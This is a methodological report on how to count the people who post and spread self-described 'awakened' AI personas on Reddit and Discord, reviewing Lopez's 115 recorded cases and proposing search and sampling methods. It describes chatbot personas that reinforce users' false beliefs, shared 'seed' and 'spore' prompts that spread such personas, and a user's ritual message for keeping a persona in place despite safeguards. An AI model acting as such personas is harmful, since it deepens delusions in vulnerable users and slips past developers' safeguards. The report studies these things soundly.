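# Counting the People Who Post and Spread AI Personas Online

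## AI personas, the people who post them, and what a count can count

An AI persona is a named character that a chatbot plays consistently and that its user treats as an individual. Since early 2025, some users of ChatGPT and similar products have said that such a character woke up during their conversations, and they have posted its writings on Reddit, Discord and personal websites. Much of the writing is about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some users also share prompts so that strangers can create similar characters in their own chatbots.

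Journalists, psychiatrists and AI safety researchers have all described people who post AI personas online, but how many there are is not well known. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes online communities with a shared vocabulary and a characteristic posting style, and adds that attempts to quantify their apparent jump in the spring of 2025 are not yet available. Anyone counting these users must first decide what to count, which is hard because one user can have several personas, post from several accounts, and pass a persona on to other people.

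### How a chatbot holds a persona

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless". The conversation seems continuous because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the first twenty messages contain a character named Orrin, who has a certain voice and talks about having awakened, the model receives all of that text before it writes the twenty-first, and the most likely continuation is another message in Orrin's voice. Each reply then adds to the text that the next reply has to fit.

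A new chat starts without that record, so the character disappears unless something carries it over. The user can write it into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which set out what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. Memory takes less effort for the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can also draw on past chats, files and a separate list of saved memories, and a saved memory remains even if the user deletes the chat it came from. Saved memories at first depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 post on the history of the feature. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on the user's chat history without a request. Orrin may therefore reappear in the next chat even if the user never tried to preserve the character.

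Users can also carry a persona into a new conversation by pasting text, without any product feature. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them asked for a ritual message that would keep the chatbot's personality in place despite safeguards, got one, and pasted it into several conversations, revising it along the way. A persona that began in ChatGPT can also continue in a competitor's model if the user pastes the text there.

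The persona's continuity depends on text and settings, many of which the user controls. The user partly decides whether Tuesday's Orrin is the same persona as Monday's, and two users with the same evidence could decide differently.

### The pattern Lopez described

The most detailed early account of these users is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez (2025) posted in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. Lopez went through Reddit accounts by hand and called the recurring characters "spiral personas". She credited a Reddit user with documenting the general pattern before her. *Part Two* (2026), an episode of the podcast Behind the Bastards, traces her essay to a July 2025 thread on the subreddit r/HighStrangeness, which may or may not be that user's work.

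Typically, someone with an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes long dormant, takes a new interest in ChatGPT and later reports having awakened an AI or says that an entity emerged. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the conversation had often started from a seed, a short prompt that people share so that other people's chatbots will take on such a persona. She tried a few seeds, and about half worked.

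The user then posts an introduction in several subreddits about AI sentience, with a short preamble followed by a long manifesto in the persona's voice about its existence and awakening. The user's earlier interests fade from the account. Soon the chatbot is producing most of the account's text, and user and persona sign it together as a "dyad". This is the communities' own word for such a pair, but it is a little misleading, since Lopez found that it was not unusual for one user to have several personas.

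After that, the dyad takes on projects. Some users publish seeds. Many write spores, which are stored descriptions meant to restore a particular persona in a new chat or another model. Most spores are for private use, though a few users spread theirs as widely as they can. A commenter on the essay reported using a compressed description like this to bring back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Other projects include manifestos, campaigns for AI rights, and new subreddits, Discord servers and websites. On some users' accounts, the human eventually stops writing and the posts become long exchanges between two personas. Moderators of general subreddits tend to shut this material down quickly, and users often respond by starting their own subreddits.

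Lopez describes the life-cycle month by month, from April to August 2025, but she arranged the phases partly for the sake of the story and warns that their timing varies a lot and their order can differ. The life-cycle is therefore a poor checklist for deciding whom to count. For example, a rule requiring an introductory post would miss a user whose first public act was to share a seed.

It also doesn't describe an illness, so a count of people who post personas is not a count of patients. Lopez set out to investigate "LLM-induced psychosis" but decided that this was the wrong category, because psychosis was the exception and many cases looked benign. Most still seemed to her to do some lesser harm, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. Pollak and colleagues also distinguish the wider phenomenon from psychosis in the clinical sense.

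A commenter objected to the word "parasitic" in Lopez's title, arguing that a user who posts strange text to help a sentient being they believe is in trouble is acting from altruism, perhaps misguided, and that hosts do not normally volunteer. Lopez answered that a relationship can be parasitic whether or not the user consents, and that the friendly cases match the same pattern as the harmful ones, so the two look alike from outside. If she is right, a count based on public posts has to include both, and finding out how many users were harmed requires other evidence.

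### Five possible totals

Reddit is a public forum where anyone can open an account under a made-up username, and one person can hold several. Posts go into subreddits, which are topic boards that users can create and volunteers moderate. Moderators can remove posts and ban accounts. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI subreddit, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had created a god or become one. Discord is a chat service made up of separate servers, which people usually join through an invitation link. Outsiders generally cannot read what a server's members write. Gizmodo reports that the spiral communities are on both platforms and gives the subreddit r/EchoSpiral as an example.

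On either platform a researcher could count personas, accounts, people, communities or posts. An invented case shows how far apart the totals can be.

One person posts on behalf of a persona, Orrin, from an old Reddit account, and soon uses the same account for a second persona, Vale. When a third persona, Quill, appears, the person opens a second account just for it. The person posts Orrin's manifesto in six existing subreddits, then founds a new subreddit and posts there 20 times from the first account and 14 times from the second.

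| What the researcher counts | Total |
| --- | --- |
| People | 1 |
| Accounts | 2 |
| Personas | 3 |
| Communities founded | 1 |
| Posts | 40 |

Every figure in the table is correct, but a reader who treated each post as a different person would overcount people by a factor of 40. Some rows also depend on a further choice about what to count. The 40 posts contain 35 different texts because the manifesto was posted six times, and a count of communities could include just the one the dyads founded or all seven they posted in.

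Errors can make a count too high or too low. A couple might share one account and be counted as one person. If ten strangers restore Orrin from a published spore, there may be one persona or ten. I don't think the facts settle which; it depends on what the count is for. A person who keeps a persona entirely private isn't counted in any row. For example, every method that relies on public posts would miss the user in the Moore logs who pasted the ritual message from chat to chat, unless that user also posted about it.

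The account is the most practical unit to start from. It has a name, a history and usually a creation date, and a second researcher can check the first one's judgement. A persona doesn't reliably have any of these. Post totals mostly reflect the habits of the heaviest posters, and a community total counts a subreddit with one active member the same as one with thousands. Most readers want to know the number of people, which nobody can observe directly and which must be estimated from the number of accounts.

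### Three groups, one inside another

After choosing what unit to count, a researcher still has to define which accounts qualify. Three groups often come up in discussions, and confusing them changes the count far more than an arithmetic error would.

The widest group consists of people who discuss AI sentience online, including philosophers, sceptics, the curious, and people who have come to mock. Its size indicates how much public interest there is in the idea that chatbots might be aware, but very little about personas. That interest is broad. Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which around 10% of adults say that AI is already conscious. The membership figure of a subreddit about AI sentience is a count of people in this group and should not be read as a number of dyads.

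It includes the persona posters, accounts that publish text written by or for their own AI persona. "For" covers users who write the preamble or speak on the persona's behalf, and "their own" excludes critics who quote someone else's manifesto. The size of this group is the number of users who have publicly taken up the part of companion or spokesperson for an AI character, which seems to be what most people want to know.

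The definition does not mention spirals. A user who posts love letters from a chatbot partner is a persona poster even if the partner never claims to have awakened, and so is a user whose persona argues against spiral beliefs, which Lopez also came across. A researcher who wants spiral personas only should say so and report that smaller number under its own name. (Strictly, the chatbot partner who never raises the subject of awareness breaks the nesting. It holds if presenting a persona in public as an individual counts as taking part in the discussion of AI sentience, and the definitions here assume that it does.)

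The innermost group is the persona spreaders, who are persona posters who also give others the means to start such a persona or urge them to do so. Persona posters qualify if they publish a seed, publish a spore for others to run, or tell readers to wake up their own chatbot. A researcher who reproduces a seed as an illustration does not qualify, because the researcher has no persona to post for. Manifestos whose stated purpose is to enter the training data of future models are harder to classify. They are aimed at models rather than readers, so under this definition they count only if they also urge readers to act.

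The number of spreaders bears on whether the phenomenon can sustain itself. If nearly all persona posters came to their personas on their own, through long chats, spreaders hardly matter and the total should depend on the chatbots' default behavior. If many started from someone else's seed, a few spreaders could account for many posters, and the total could keep growing even after a company changes its model. Counting spreaders isn't enough to tell which is happening, because someone who publishes a seed counts as a spreader even if nobody uses it.

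### Whether the persona is what spreads

All of this treats the persona as the thing that users post and pass on. Lopez goes further and treats the persona as the agent, with the language model as a mere substrate. Raymond Douglas, in a later essay that applies the biology of parasites to her cases, disagrees about what is replicating. Douglas argues that it is a pattern of information that can live in models and in people, more like a virus than a bacterium. The persona is closer to a symptom of this pattern, though it appears to reproduce whenever it seeds a new conversation. The human who posts the seed is a host rather than the parasite, and Douglas argues that the same holds on the AI side.

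The persona's apparent character therefore reveals little about the pattern. A gentle persona that asks only for friendship could still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively, because that kind of text gets people to copy it.

On Douglas's view, a count would cover lineages of text instead of personas. Orrin and Vale would be one case if both came from the same seed, and Orrin under a new name would still be the same case. But lineages are hard to trace, because copies change and because similar texts need not have a common ancestor. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with AI agents that self-spreading text could keep spreading just as well while its original message faded, so a search for the original wording would miss later copies. Lopez thinks the major themes arose independently in most cases, citing users who were upset to find what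 they took for their own insights in other people's posts. A commenter on her essay suggested that a seed may carry hardly any information and only trigger something the model was already disposed to do, as a misfolded protein makes its neighbours misfold. If so, there are few real lineages to find.

This dispute affects counts of accounts less. On Douglas's view, an account stands for a host, much as a patient does in the count of an infection, and a researcher can count hosts without deciding what infected them. The definition of a spreader would have to widen slightly to include accounts that pass on a seed without having a persona of their own. The definition used here leaves those accounts out, so a researcher who wants to test Douglas's idea should record them separately.

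## The counts made so far

Only Adele Lopez appears to have counted persona posters directly. She recorded 115 cases on Reddit while researching *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, and gave the number in replies to readers who asked how many people were affected. Press figures for the number of "spiralists" also trace back to her.

### How Lopez got to 115

Lopez looked through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. She searched and recorded by hand, without AI assistance, in case things were far worse than she expected and the models sabotaged the research. The work, including the writing and some follow-up posts, took almost a month of her productive time.

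She had gone through about half of the subreddits in one directory of these communities, plus some that the directory left out. All 115 cases are from Reddit, though she noticed similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn. She had also seen many more cases on Reddit that she never recorded, and she described herself as not very organized about this sort of data collection. The total therefore depends partly on how long she kept recording, and would presumably have been higher after another month even if nobody new had started posting.

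The essay describes a pattern and some signs of it, such as the triangular alchemical symbols that Lopez called a good tell. It gives no rule for deciding whether an account was a case, or whether one user with two accounts was one case or two. Its cases are probably closest to persona posters whose personas fit the spiral pattern.

Lopez thought maybe 30% of the accounts were newly created, and she couldn't tell whether their owners had earlier ones. If that share applies to the 115 accounts on the list, about 35 were new. The list could represent 115 people if the new accounts all belong to people who joined Reddit to post for a persona, or about 80 if they all belong to people with older accounts on the list.

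### From 115 to thousands

Lopez estimated the total three times in the comments. She first guessed "thousands to ten-thousands". In another reply, she put the low end at about 2,000 and the high end in the tens of thousands. In a third, she gave a range of 2,000 to 10,000 and said she was "not at all confident" of it.

No calculation links the 115 cases to any of these ranges. Even if searching the rest of the directory had doubled the list to 230, most of the estimated total would still have to come from somewhere else. Doubling is a generous assumption, since some of the 115 came from outside the directory.

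| Estimated total | Multiple of the 115 recorded | Multiple of 230 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 87 | 43 |
| 20,000 (the least that "tens of thousands" could mean) | 174 | 87 |

The low end is plausible, given the cases Lopez saw but didn't record and the platforms she didn't search. The high end is harder to reach from Reddit. She described many of the small subreddits as having about ten subscribers, with hardly anyone but the creator posting. If the unsearched ones are similar, each would add roughly one account. A total of 10,000 or more would then have to include large numbers of people on other platforms or people who never post. Lopez imagined that there were a sizeable number of people who never post, but it isn't clear whether her estimates include them. A commenter who did include them thought more than a million was plausible.

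Lopez compared her estimate with one outside figure. A commenter had cited the blog Astral Codex Ten as suggesting that AI psychosis affects roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 users. Lopez assumed ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so the lower rate gives 8,000 cases, which is within her range. The higher rate gives 80,000, so the agreement depends on using the lower one. She acknowledged that the two figures measure different things, since hers is not an estimate of psychosis.

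In a footnote to the essay, Lopez estimates that there were 15.8 billion GPT-4o chats between April 1 and August 7, 2025, a much larger number that could be mistaken for a count of personas. She assumed 190 million daily users who each started one new chat a day, with GPT-4o serving 65% of them. She used the estimate to argue that even a tiny chance of personhood per chat could matter morally. The footnote doesn't include an estimate of how many of those chats involved a spiral persona.

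### What the 115 cases can support

The list is decent evidence that the pattern recurs across many accounts. It also gives a rough minimum for the number of accounts, if Lopez judged them correctly and few were jokes or deliberate fiction. Reading by hand is probably most useful for description. By reading account histories, Lopez noticed that dormant accounts had become active again and that old interests had faded, both of which a keyword search would have missed.

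Lopez has not published her records, so nobody can measure how often a second reader would agree with her judgements, and anyone who repeats her search can't tell which of their cases she had already found. One commenter asked for a table with dates, anonymized user IDs, subreddits and tags for the features she described, along with any code. Without evidence that others could verify, this commenter thought it unlikely that the trend was widespread. Another proposed a dataset that researchers could share privately, to keep it out of AI training data, and asked whether Lopez would start it with her cases. She told a third commenter that she hoped to record data more systematically.

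The list can't give a rate because the number of accounts she examined is too vague. The recorded cases are 38% of the accounts if she looked at 300, but under 6% if she looked at 2,000. Both figures are too low by an unknown amount because she left many cases unrecorded. She also looked at accounts that already seemed like possible cases, so even an exact percentage wouldn't apply to the members of a subreddit, let alone to all ChatGPT users.

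It also can't show a trend, which would take at least two counts made with the same effort. Lopez's impression in the comments was that the phenomenon was still increasing, though more slowly than before August 2025. The essay describes a noticeable cooling off that month. Both could be right if the number of people ever involved kept rising while many of them posted less.

Her list of predictors has a similar problem. She writes that the strongest appear to be psychedelics and heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. To test this, a researcher would need to know how common these are among comparable Reddit users who don't post for a persona. Subreddits full of mystical writing probably attract people with an interest in mysticism whether or not they have a persona.

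### The dispute over "most cases"

One commenter called it deeply unsupported to claim that "most cases" were "clearly" parasitic, and asked whether Lopez had data or only her own impression. The commenter added that the claim seemed to imply that most people who come across the phenomenon are delusional. Lopez replied that it was her own assessment, agreed that she might have overstated it, and edited the essay to say that most cases "seem parasitic in nature to me".

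The edit lowered the stated confidence but kept the claim about the majority. She told a different critic that she had tried writing that most instances were not harmful but couldn't honestly say so. She offered no tally, however. When the first commenter asked how many people were becoming delusional, she gave only the total of 115, which includes non-delusional cases. Elsewhere in the comments, she said she had only one good example of a transcript in which a spiral persona induced "psychosis", by which she meant severe delusion rather than the clinical condition.

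Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as harm. If reinforcing the belief that a chatbot has awakened is enough, nearly every spiral case is parasitic by definition and there is no need to count them. But Lopez told another commenter that she wasn't concerned about people who simply believe that their AI is conscious and their friend. Her view was based on a guess that the typical case is a milder version of what one commenter had described, a months-long episode with grandiose delusions and little need for sleep, and she said she hoped to find out whether that was true.

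### Later counts and neighboring datasets

*Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote for the nonprofit CivAI in March 2026, comes closest to an update but gives no new total. It still says, again without a tally, that most spiral personas seem harmful. It adds that the personas began to orchestrate projects in about 30% of cases (a separate figure from the 30% of accounts that were new), and that about 50% of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped "spiral-posting" since OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025.

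CivAI doesn't give the number of accounts behind either percentage. If both are percentages of the original 115 accounts, about 35 had projects and about 57 had stopped. The figure for projects is low for something the 2025 essay called "a very consistent development". The pattern may be less uniform than it first seemed, or Lopez may have changed what she counted as a project.

The figure for stopping is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because Reddit users often drop subjects. Half of the people who took up some other intense hobby in the spring of 2025 might also have stopped posting about it by the following March. An account can also stop posting in a subreddit because moderators banned it, as r/accelerate's moderators did to some users.

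As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent recount, a shared dataset of cases or a replication. In August 2026, Pollak and colleagues listed images that recur in these communities' output, including mirrors, portals and strange attractors, but did not report how many accounts use them.

Researchers have collected data on related groups. *Technically Love* (2026) sorts 3,292 Reddit posts about AI companions and romance into themes. Technical issues make up 31% of the posts, platform governance 26%, and positive intimate relationships 6% (200 posts). Unlike Lopez's count, the study has a fixed dataset and defined categories. But it counts posts, many of which are complaints about bugs or content rules, so it doesn't show how many people post AI personas.

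The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are closer to this report's subject. Their summaries of several users list beliefs about AI sentience, sometimes along with rituals, and one user came to see the chatbot as omniscient and sacred. However, the 19 people in the study had reported psychological harm, so their logs can't show how common such beliefs are among chatbot users in general. Private logs also don't show who went on to post in public.

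### Where the press figures come from

The most specific press figure is in a French article, *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, where Loupia (2026) writes that Lopez recorded around 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Lopez reported recording 115 cases, all on Reddit, and gave 10,000 as the top of a range she had little confidence in. Most likely, someone reported her guess as a count. She may have given a newer figure in an interview, but her own article from five months earlier has no such total, and 10,000 cases would be 87 times as many as she listed by hand. Loupia also dates the belief from 2024, whereas Lopez found almost nothing that fit the pattern before January 2025.

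*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that cites The Verge, reports that Lopez found the pattern across thousands of conversations between humans and chatbots. In Lopez's own essay, "thousands" is instead the upper end of the number of accounts she looked through, many of which were presumably not cases, and she says she found only a few transcripts. Brinsa adds that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, which fits Lopez's description of subreddits where the creator is almost the only one posting.

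Other coverage gives no number. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* both draw on Lopez and on a Rolling Stone report that features her, so neither independently confirms her count. The Week calls spiralism "still niche", which is compatible with any of her estimates, since even 10,000 people would be 1 in 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users.

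Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* reports OpenAI as saying that thousands of users show signs of mania or psychosis each week. Those users need not have a persona, so the figure can't serve as a count of spiralists.

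## Finding the communities and collecting their posts

Since nobody can repeat Lopez's count, a new one should start with a sampling frame. This is the list of communities, searches or accounts where the researcher will look for cases, so an account outside it can't be counted.

Reddit has no category for people who post AI personas, so the researcher has to build a sampling frame. The site is too large to read in full. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which compares search-engine results with nearly complete data from Reddit and Twitter, included 336,949 subreddits that had posts or comments in January 2023 alone. The researcher has to combine several search methods, because each misses different people.

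### Ways of finding communities

The easiest first step is to finish searching the subreddit directory that Lopez half searched. The directory contains only what its compiler knew about at the last edit, so it will lack newer subreddits and probably most of those in languages the compiler doesn't read. Some of the listed subreddits may have since been banned or gone private, but their names should stay on the list because an archive may still hold their posts.

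Searching for communities by keyword is easier to repeat. *Technically Love*, the study of posts about AI romance, used search terms that included "ai_romance", "ai_companion" and "ai_girlfriend". For each subreddit found, a program collected the name, the description and a few highly upvoted posts, then classified the subreddit by whether it was mainly about romantic or sexual relationships with AI. The researchers set the terms, sampling limits and criteria before collecting any data, and found 72 candidates. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched Reddit for "AI companion", "AI boyfriend", "AI girlfriend", "chatbot relationship" and "virtual partner", and found 70.

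A count of persona posters could use the same design with terms such as "AI sentience", "awakened AI" and "dyad". It would still miss any subreddit whose name and description avoid those terms, which could happen if someone named a subreddit after Orrin, the invented persona from the earlier example. The yes-or-no test would presumably also miss some persona posters who post in subreddits mainly about something else, such as ChatGPT or consciousness. A relevant name doesn't guarantee relevant posts either. Only 24 of the 60 subreddits that *Technically Love* downloaded contributed posts to its final set, although its filters were strict.

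Once the researcher has some candidate accounts, they can find more communities by snowball sampling, which means listing every other subreddit where the candidates have posted, looking there for new candidates, and repeating. This should work well for the user Lopez describes as typical, who posts the same introduction in a series of subreddits. She also noticed that outsiders who posted in the very small subreddits were usually promoting another AI subreddit, so the researcher can follow those promotions to more communities.

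However, she found that most users were absorbed in their own AI, rarely posted about anyone else's and had only a loose sense of community. Some users therefore have few links to others, and snowball sampling will never reach a user who founded one subreddit and posted nowhere else. An old account's history may also lead to subreddits about cooking or football, so the researcher should follow an account only into places where it posted persona material.

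Searching all of Reddit for typical phrases or symbols can find those isolated users. (The next section covers which phrases and symbols are reliable enough to use.) The search misses personas that write in plain English. It also misses text inside pictures, which matters because many of these accounts post AI-generated images containing manifestos and poems. The results will include many posts by critics and journalists.

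The results of a text search also depend heavily on its settings. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used the PullPush archive to search for 21 terms in each of 11 subreddits about AI companions. Of the 231 combinations, 188 returned at least one post. Some terms, such as "my Replika", were unlikely to appear often in a subreddit for a competing app, so the 43 empty searches don't show that nobody in those subreddits was discussing relationships.

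The limit on results matters more for anyone who wants a total. Fabes took at most two pages of 50 posts for each combination, so a term with 100 matches and a term with 5,000 would have contributed the same number. After removing duplicates he had 7,240 posts, an unknown fraction of all the matching ones. That may be enough to describe what people talk about, but a researcher counting accounts has to keep requesting pages until none are left.

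Searches also return many posts that aren't cases. Fabes chose terms that leaned towards love and attachment, but only 45% of the 5,504 posts he analyzed were about the user's own relationship with a bot. If a search for persona posters were equally precise, more than half of the hits would be about something else.

### Subreddits with ten subscribers

Agarwal and colleagues narrowed 70 candidate communities to seven. Each community had to be about AI companions that people use socially, have members who described their own day-to-day interactions, and have at least 6,000 members, a minimum meant to ensure enough posting activity. That minimum is reasonable for a study of how people describe their companions, because a few large communities supply more posts than anyone can read.

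A minimum of 6,000 members would ruin a count of persona posters, because many of the subreddits that Lopez found have only about ten subscribers. Their posts get one upvote or none. Even a minimum of 50 would exclude these subreddits.

The number of members is also a poor predictor of the number of posts, even among large communities. In the data Agarwal and colleagues collected, r/Chatbots has 1.2 million members and 13,082 posts, while r/replika has 81,000 members and 155,025 posts.

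Cut-offs based on popularity fail for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues kept posts from r/CharacterAI, their largest community by membership, only if they scored above 25. Almost nothing in the subreddits Lopez described would meet that threshold. *Technically Love* used highly upvoted posts to judge what a subreddit was about, which can't work well where nobody votes. It also dropped 12 subreddits that had one post or none. The dropped posts were bare links, but in a persona count a subreddit's only post could be someone's abandoned introduction, so the researcher should open it.

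Setting a minimum size for subreddits tends to disproportionately exclude people whom larger communities have turned away, because many users founded their subreddits after moderators elsewhere had removed their posts. Some of these people will still turn up through posts they made elsewhere, if those posts survive.

If there are too many small subreddits to read, the researcher can read a random sample. Suppose the search finds 600 subreddits with fewer than 50 subscribers. The researcher reads 100 of them at random and finds that 40 contain a candidate account that hasn't turned up anywhere else. The estimate for all 600 is then 240 such subreddits, with a 95% margin of about 53 either way. That margin is wide, but the estimate is much better than the zero that a size cut-off would give. One person may found several subreddits, so the researcher should assign each account to the earliest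 one it founded and ignore it in the rest.

### Why subscriber totals don't add up

Adding up subscribers is a poor way to measure the size of the communities. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reports about 5.4 million subscriptions across 11 subreddits and notes that this includes repeats. Someone who subscribes to r/Replika, r/CharacterAI and r/spirituality counts three times. The list also includes r/islam and r/Christianity, because the study covers spiritual guidance as well as companionship, so much of the total probably has little to do with AI.

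The number of different subscribers across several subreddits is between the subscriber count of the largest one and the sum of all their counts. For the seven communities in *Frictionless Love*, that is between 1.5 million and about 2.9 million. Nobody outside Reddit can narrow this range, because Reddit doesn't publish the names of a subreddit's subscribers. Many subscribers never post, and some have abandoned their accounts.

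Authors are a better basis for the count than subscribers because surviving posts normally carry a username, so a program can recognize the same account in two subreddits. *Technically Love*, for example, reports that 391,191 Reddit users wrote the 1,383,641 posts in its initial dataset. A count of persona posters should likewise start from one merged list of authors and leave out subscriber figures.

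### When to stop searching

One reproducible rule is to search in rounds and stop when further rounds add few new accounts. The invented figures below show how this works and how it can mislead.

| Round | Method | New candidate accounts | Running total | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Directory | 220 | 220 | |
| 2 | Keyword search for communities | 90 | 310 | 41% |
| 3 | Following accounts and promotions | 31 | 341 | 10% |
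| 4 | Following the accounts from round 3 | 5 | 346 | 1.5% |
| 5 | Text search of all Reddit | 48 | 394 | 14% |
| 6 | Text search with different terms | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| 7 | Following the accounts from rounds 5 and 6 | 4 | 404 | 1.0% |

The snowball search runs out of links after round 4, but that doesn't mean the search is complete, because the text search then finds 48 people who had no contact with anyone in the network. A sensible rule is to stop when two rounds in a row, using different methods, each add less than 2%. The researcher should choose the threshold before starting, because it is easy to feel finished when tired.

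Each round also needs a minimum amount of work, because a round that checks only three subreddits will add hardly anyone, even if many people remain to be found. The researcher needs a cutoff date for posts as well, since new people may start posting during the search. Posts made after that date don't count, even if they turn up in a later round.

A search that meets the rule has found what its methods can reach, but it can still miss someone whose persona writes in plain language in a subreddit named after the persona. If the researcher records every round in which an account appears, including repeats, they can later use the overlaps to help estimate how many accounts were missed in every round.

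### Where to get the posts

Until 2023, most of this work would have relied on Pushshift, a searchable archive of Reddit's posts and comments. Reddit then cut off Pushshift's access. Reddit's own API, which programs use to request data, was once open to anyone, but Reddit now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). The main options for a new count are this API and two independent archives, Arctic Shift and PullPush.

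NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of the platform's openness to researchers, reports that Reddit's official API is free for research and can search content and retrieve a user's submissions, but doesn't give access to all public content. In NetLab's tests, the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how the results were sorted, and searches couldn't be limited to a custom date range. A researcher who uses the API should run each search under every sort order and merge the results.

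Older posts can also be hard to retrieve. *PETLP* (2025) describes a June 2023 test on 18 subreddits about current affairs, in which posts older than about six months became increasingly difficult to retrieve. *PETLP* interprets this as a sign of a rolling six-month window, but a limit on the number of posts per listing could produce the same pattern, because the newest posts in a busy news subreddit would fill the listing. The difference matters for very small subreddits, because one with 60 posts would come back complete under a post limit but without its early posts under a time window. The researcher can check which applies by requesting every post from a tiny subreddit that is more than a year old.

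Huang and colleagues collected the last 500 posts from each of their 11 subreddits. Those posts may cover a very short time in a community as large as r/CharacterAI, but could go back months or years in a quiet one. Collecting a fixed number of posts is a bigger problem for a count than for a study of themes, because a count needs posts from the same period in every community.

Since late 2023, Reddit has also run a separate programme for researchers. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) reports that the programme is open only to people affiliated with an institution, limits the rate of queries and the size of results, and reportedly has limited historical data. There are also reports that Reddit reviews work before publication, but the audit could not confirm this as a general rule. The programme has worked for some projects, including *WikiReddit* (2025), a public dataset for tracing how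 attention moves between Wikipedia and Reddit.

*Technically Love* and *Frictionless Love* both took their posts from the Arctic Shift archive. *Technically Love* downloaded complete subreddit histories on August 13, 2025, and its latest posts are from August 12, so the archive was about a day behind. Agarwal and colleagues compared the archive with up to 1,000 recent posts per community from Reddit's official API, and every post appeared in both with the same content. This is good evidence that the archive is reliable for recent posts in large communities. The check doesn't cover the subreddits with ten subscribers, or posts that have since disappeared from Reddit, which the official API can no longer supply.

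Arctic Shift's text search covers one subreddit or one user at a time, according to Archivarix's *arctic shift*, a third-party description. That suits a researcher who wants the full history of a known community or account, and makes the snowball rounds fairly easy. To search all of Reddit at once, the researcher has to download the archive's bulk files and search them on a local machine. Arctic Shift supplies a Python script that reads a file row by row and advises users to be "(very) patient".

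The January 2023 data in *Digital Gatekeepers* contains about 36 million posts and 254 million comments. At that rate, the five months from April to August 2025, which cover the phases Lopez describes, would contain about 180 million posts and 1.3 billion comments, and searching them all would take a long time. It makes sense to search the posts first, since introductions and manifestos are usually posts, and to search comments only if time allows.

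**PullPush** can search the text of posts and comments across all of Reddit without a key or login. However, Apify, whose commercial *Reddit Historical Archive Scraper* is built on PullPush, says the archive's index stops around May 2025. If so, a search would cover the first weeks of the boom that Lopez dates to April but none of the following summer. Fabes, who collected his posts in July 2026 without a date filter, would have found nothing from the previous 14 months or so. Searching for a few recent posts that are known to exist would help show whether the index is current.

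| | Official Reddit API | Arctic Shift | PullPush |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | All of Reddit, but results vary with sort order | One subreddit or user at a time; the rest through bulk files | All of Reddit |
| Delay | None, but older posts can be hard to reach | About a day in August 2025 | Index may end around May 2025 |
| Posts deleted since | Text no longer available | May keep a copy; takes removal requests | May keep a copy; takes removal requests |
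| Access | Reddit approves case by case | Open | Open |

For most counts, the best combination is probably Arctic Shift for past posts and the official API to check which are still up. The researcher should record the date of every download, because comparing the two sources also shows what has disappeared.

No archive is complete. *Digital Gatekeepers* notes that Pushshift could lack posts that Reddit had marked as spam, posts that moderators or users had removed before the archive copied them, and posts in quarantined subreddits, which Reddit puts behind a warning. Its successors probably have similar gaps. People who paste one manifesto into a dozen subreddits are more likely than most to trigger a spam filter, so these gaps may affect persona posters more than ordinary users.

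The researcher should keep the raw text from every source and filter it afterwards. *Technically Love* removed posts with fewer than four words and posts in which more than a quarter of the words were not English. Both rules helped its analysis, but they would delete a message written entirely in symbols, which some personas produce. In Fabes's data, the download generally cut posts off at 3,000 characters, and 809 posts (11%) were at least that long. A dyad's joint signature usually comes at the end of the text, so cutting off a long manifesto can remove the clearest evidence that a persona wrote it.

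### What Discord allows

Some dyads run Discord servers, but Discord has no equivalent of the Reddit archives. Someone with a working invitation link can usually see a server's name and approximate number of members before joining, but not its messages. Discord's public directory, Discovery, lists only servers that meet certain requirements, including a minimum size that rules out a server with ten members.

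Discord's terms forbid scraping without its written consent, and it also bans automating ordinary user accounts. A researcher who joins a server with a personal account and runs a script to save the messages breaks those rules, even if the invitation was posted in public. It is safer to ask the server's owner for permission, tell the members about the study, and get Discord's consent for any automated collection. Some owners will refuse, and the servers whose owners agree may differ from the rest, perhaps by being calmer or less suspicious of outsiders.

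Existing data doesn't fill the gap. *Discord Unveiled*, a dataset published in 2025, contains more than two billion messages from 3,167 public servers. Its compilers chose servers from Discovery, collected the messages through Discord's API and anonymized the users. The messages end in 2024, so they could help show what was on Discord before the boom of 2025, but not the boom itself.

A researcher can make a more modest count, of the Discord servers that persona posters have advertised on Reddit, without reading any messages. The researcher collects the invitations posted there and records each server's name, its approximate membership and the date. The memberships can't be added together, for the same reason that subreddit subscriptions can't. A dead link doesn't show that a server has closed, since many invitations expire automatically. The researcher should state with the final count that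 it excludes people who use only Discord.

### Protecting the people in the data

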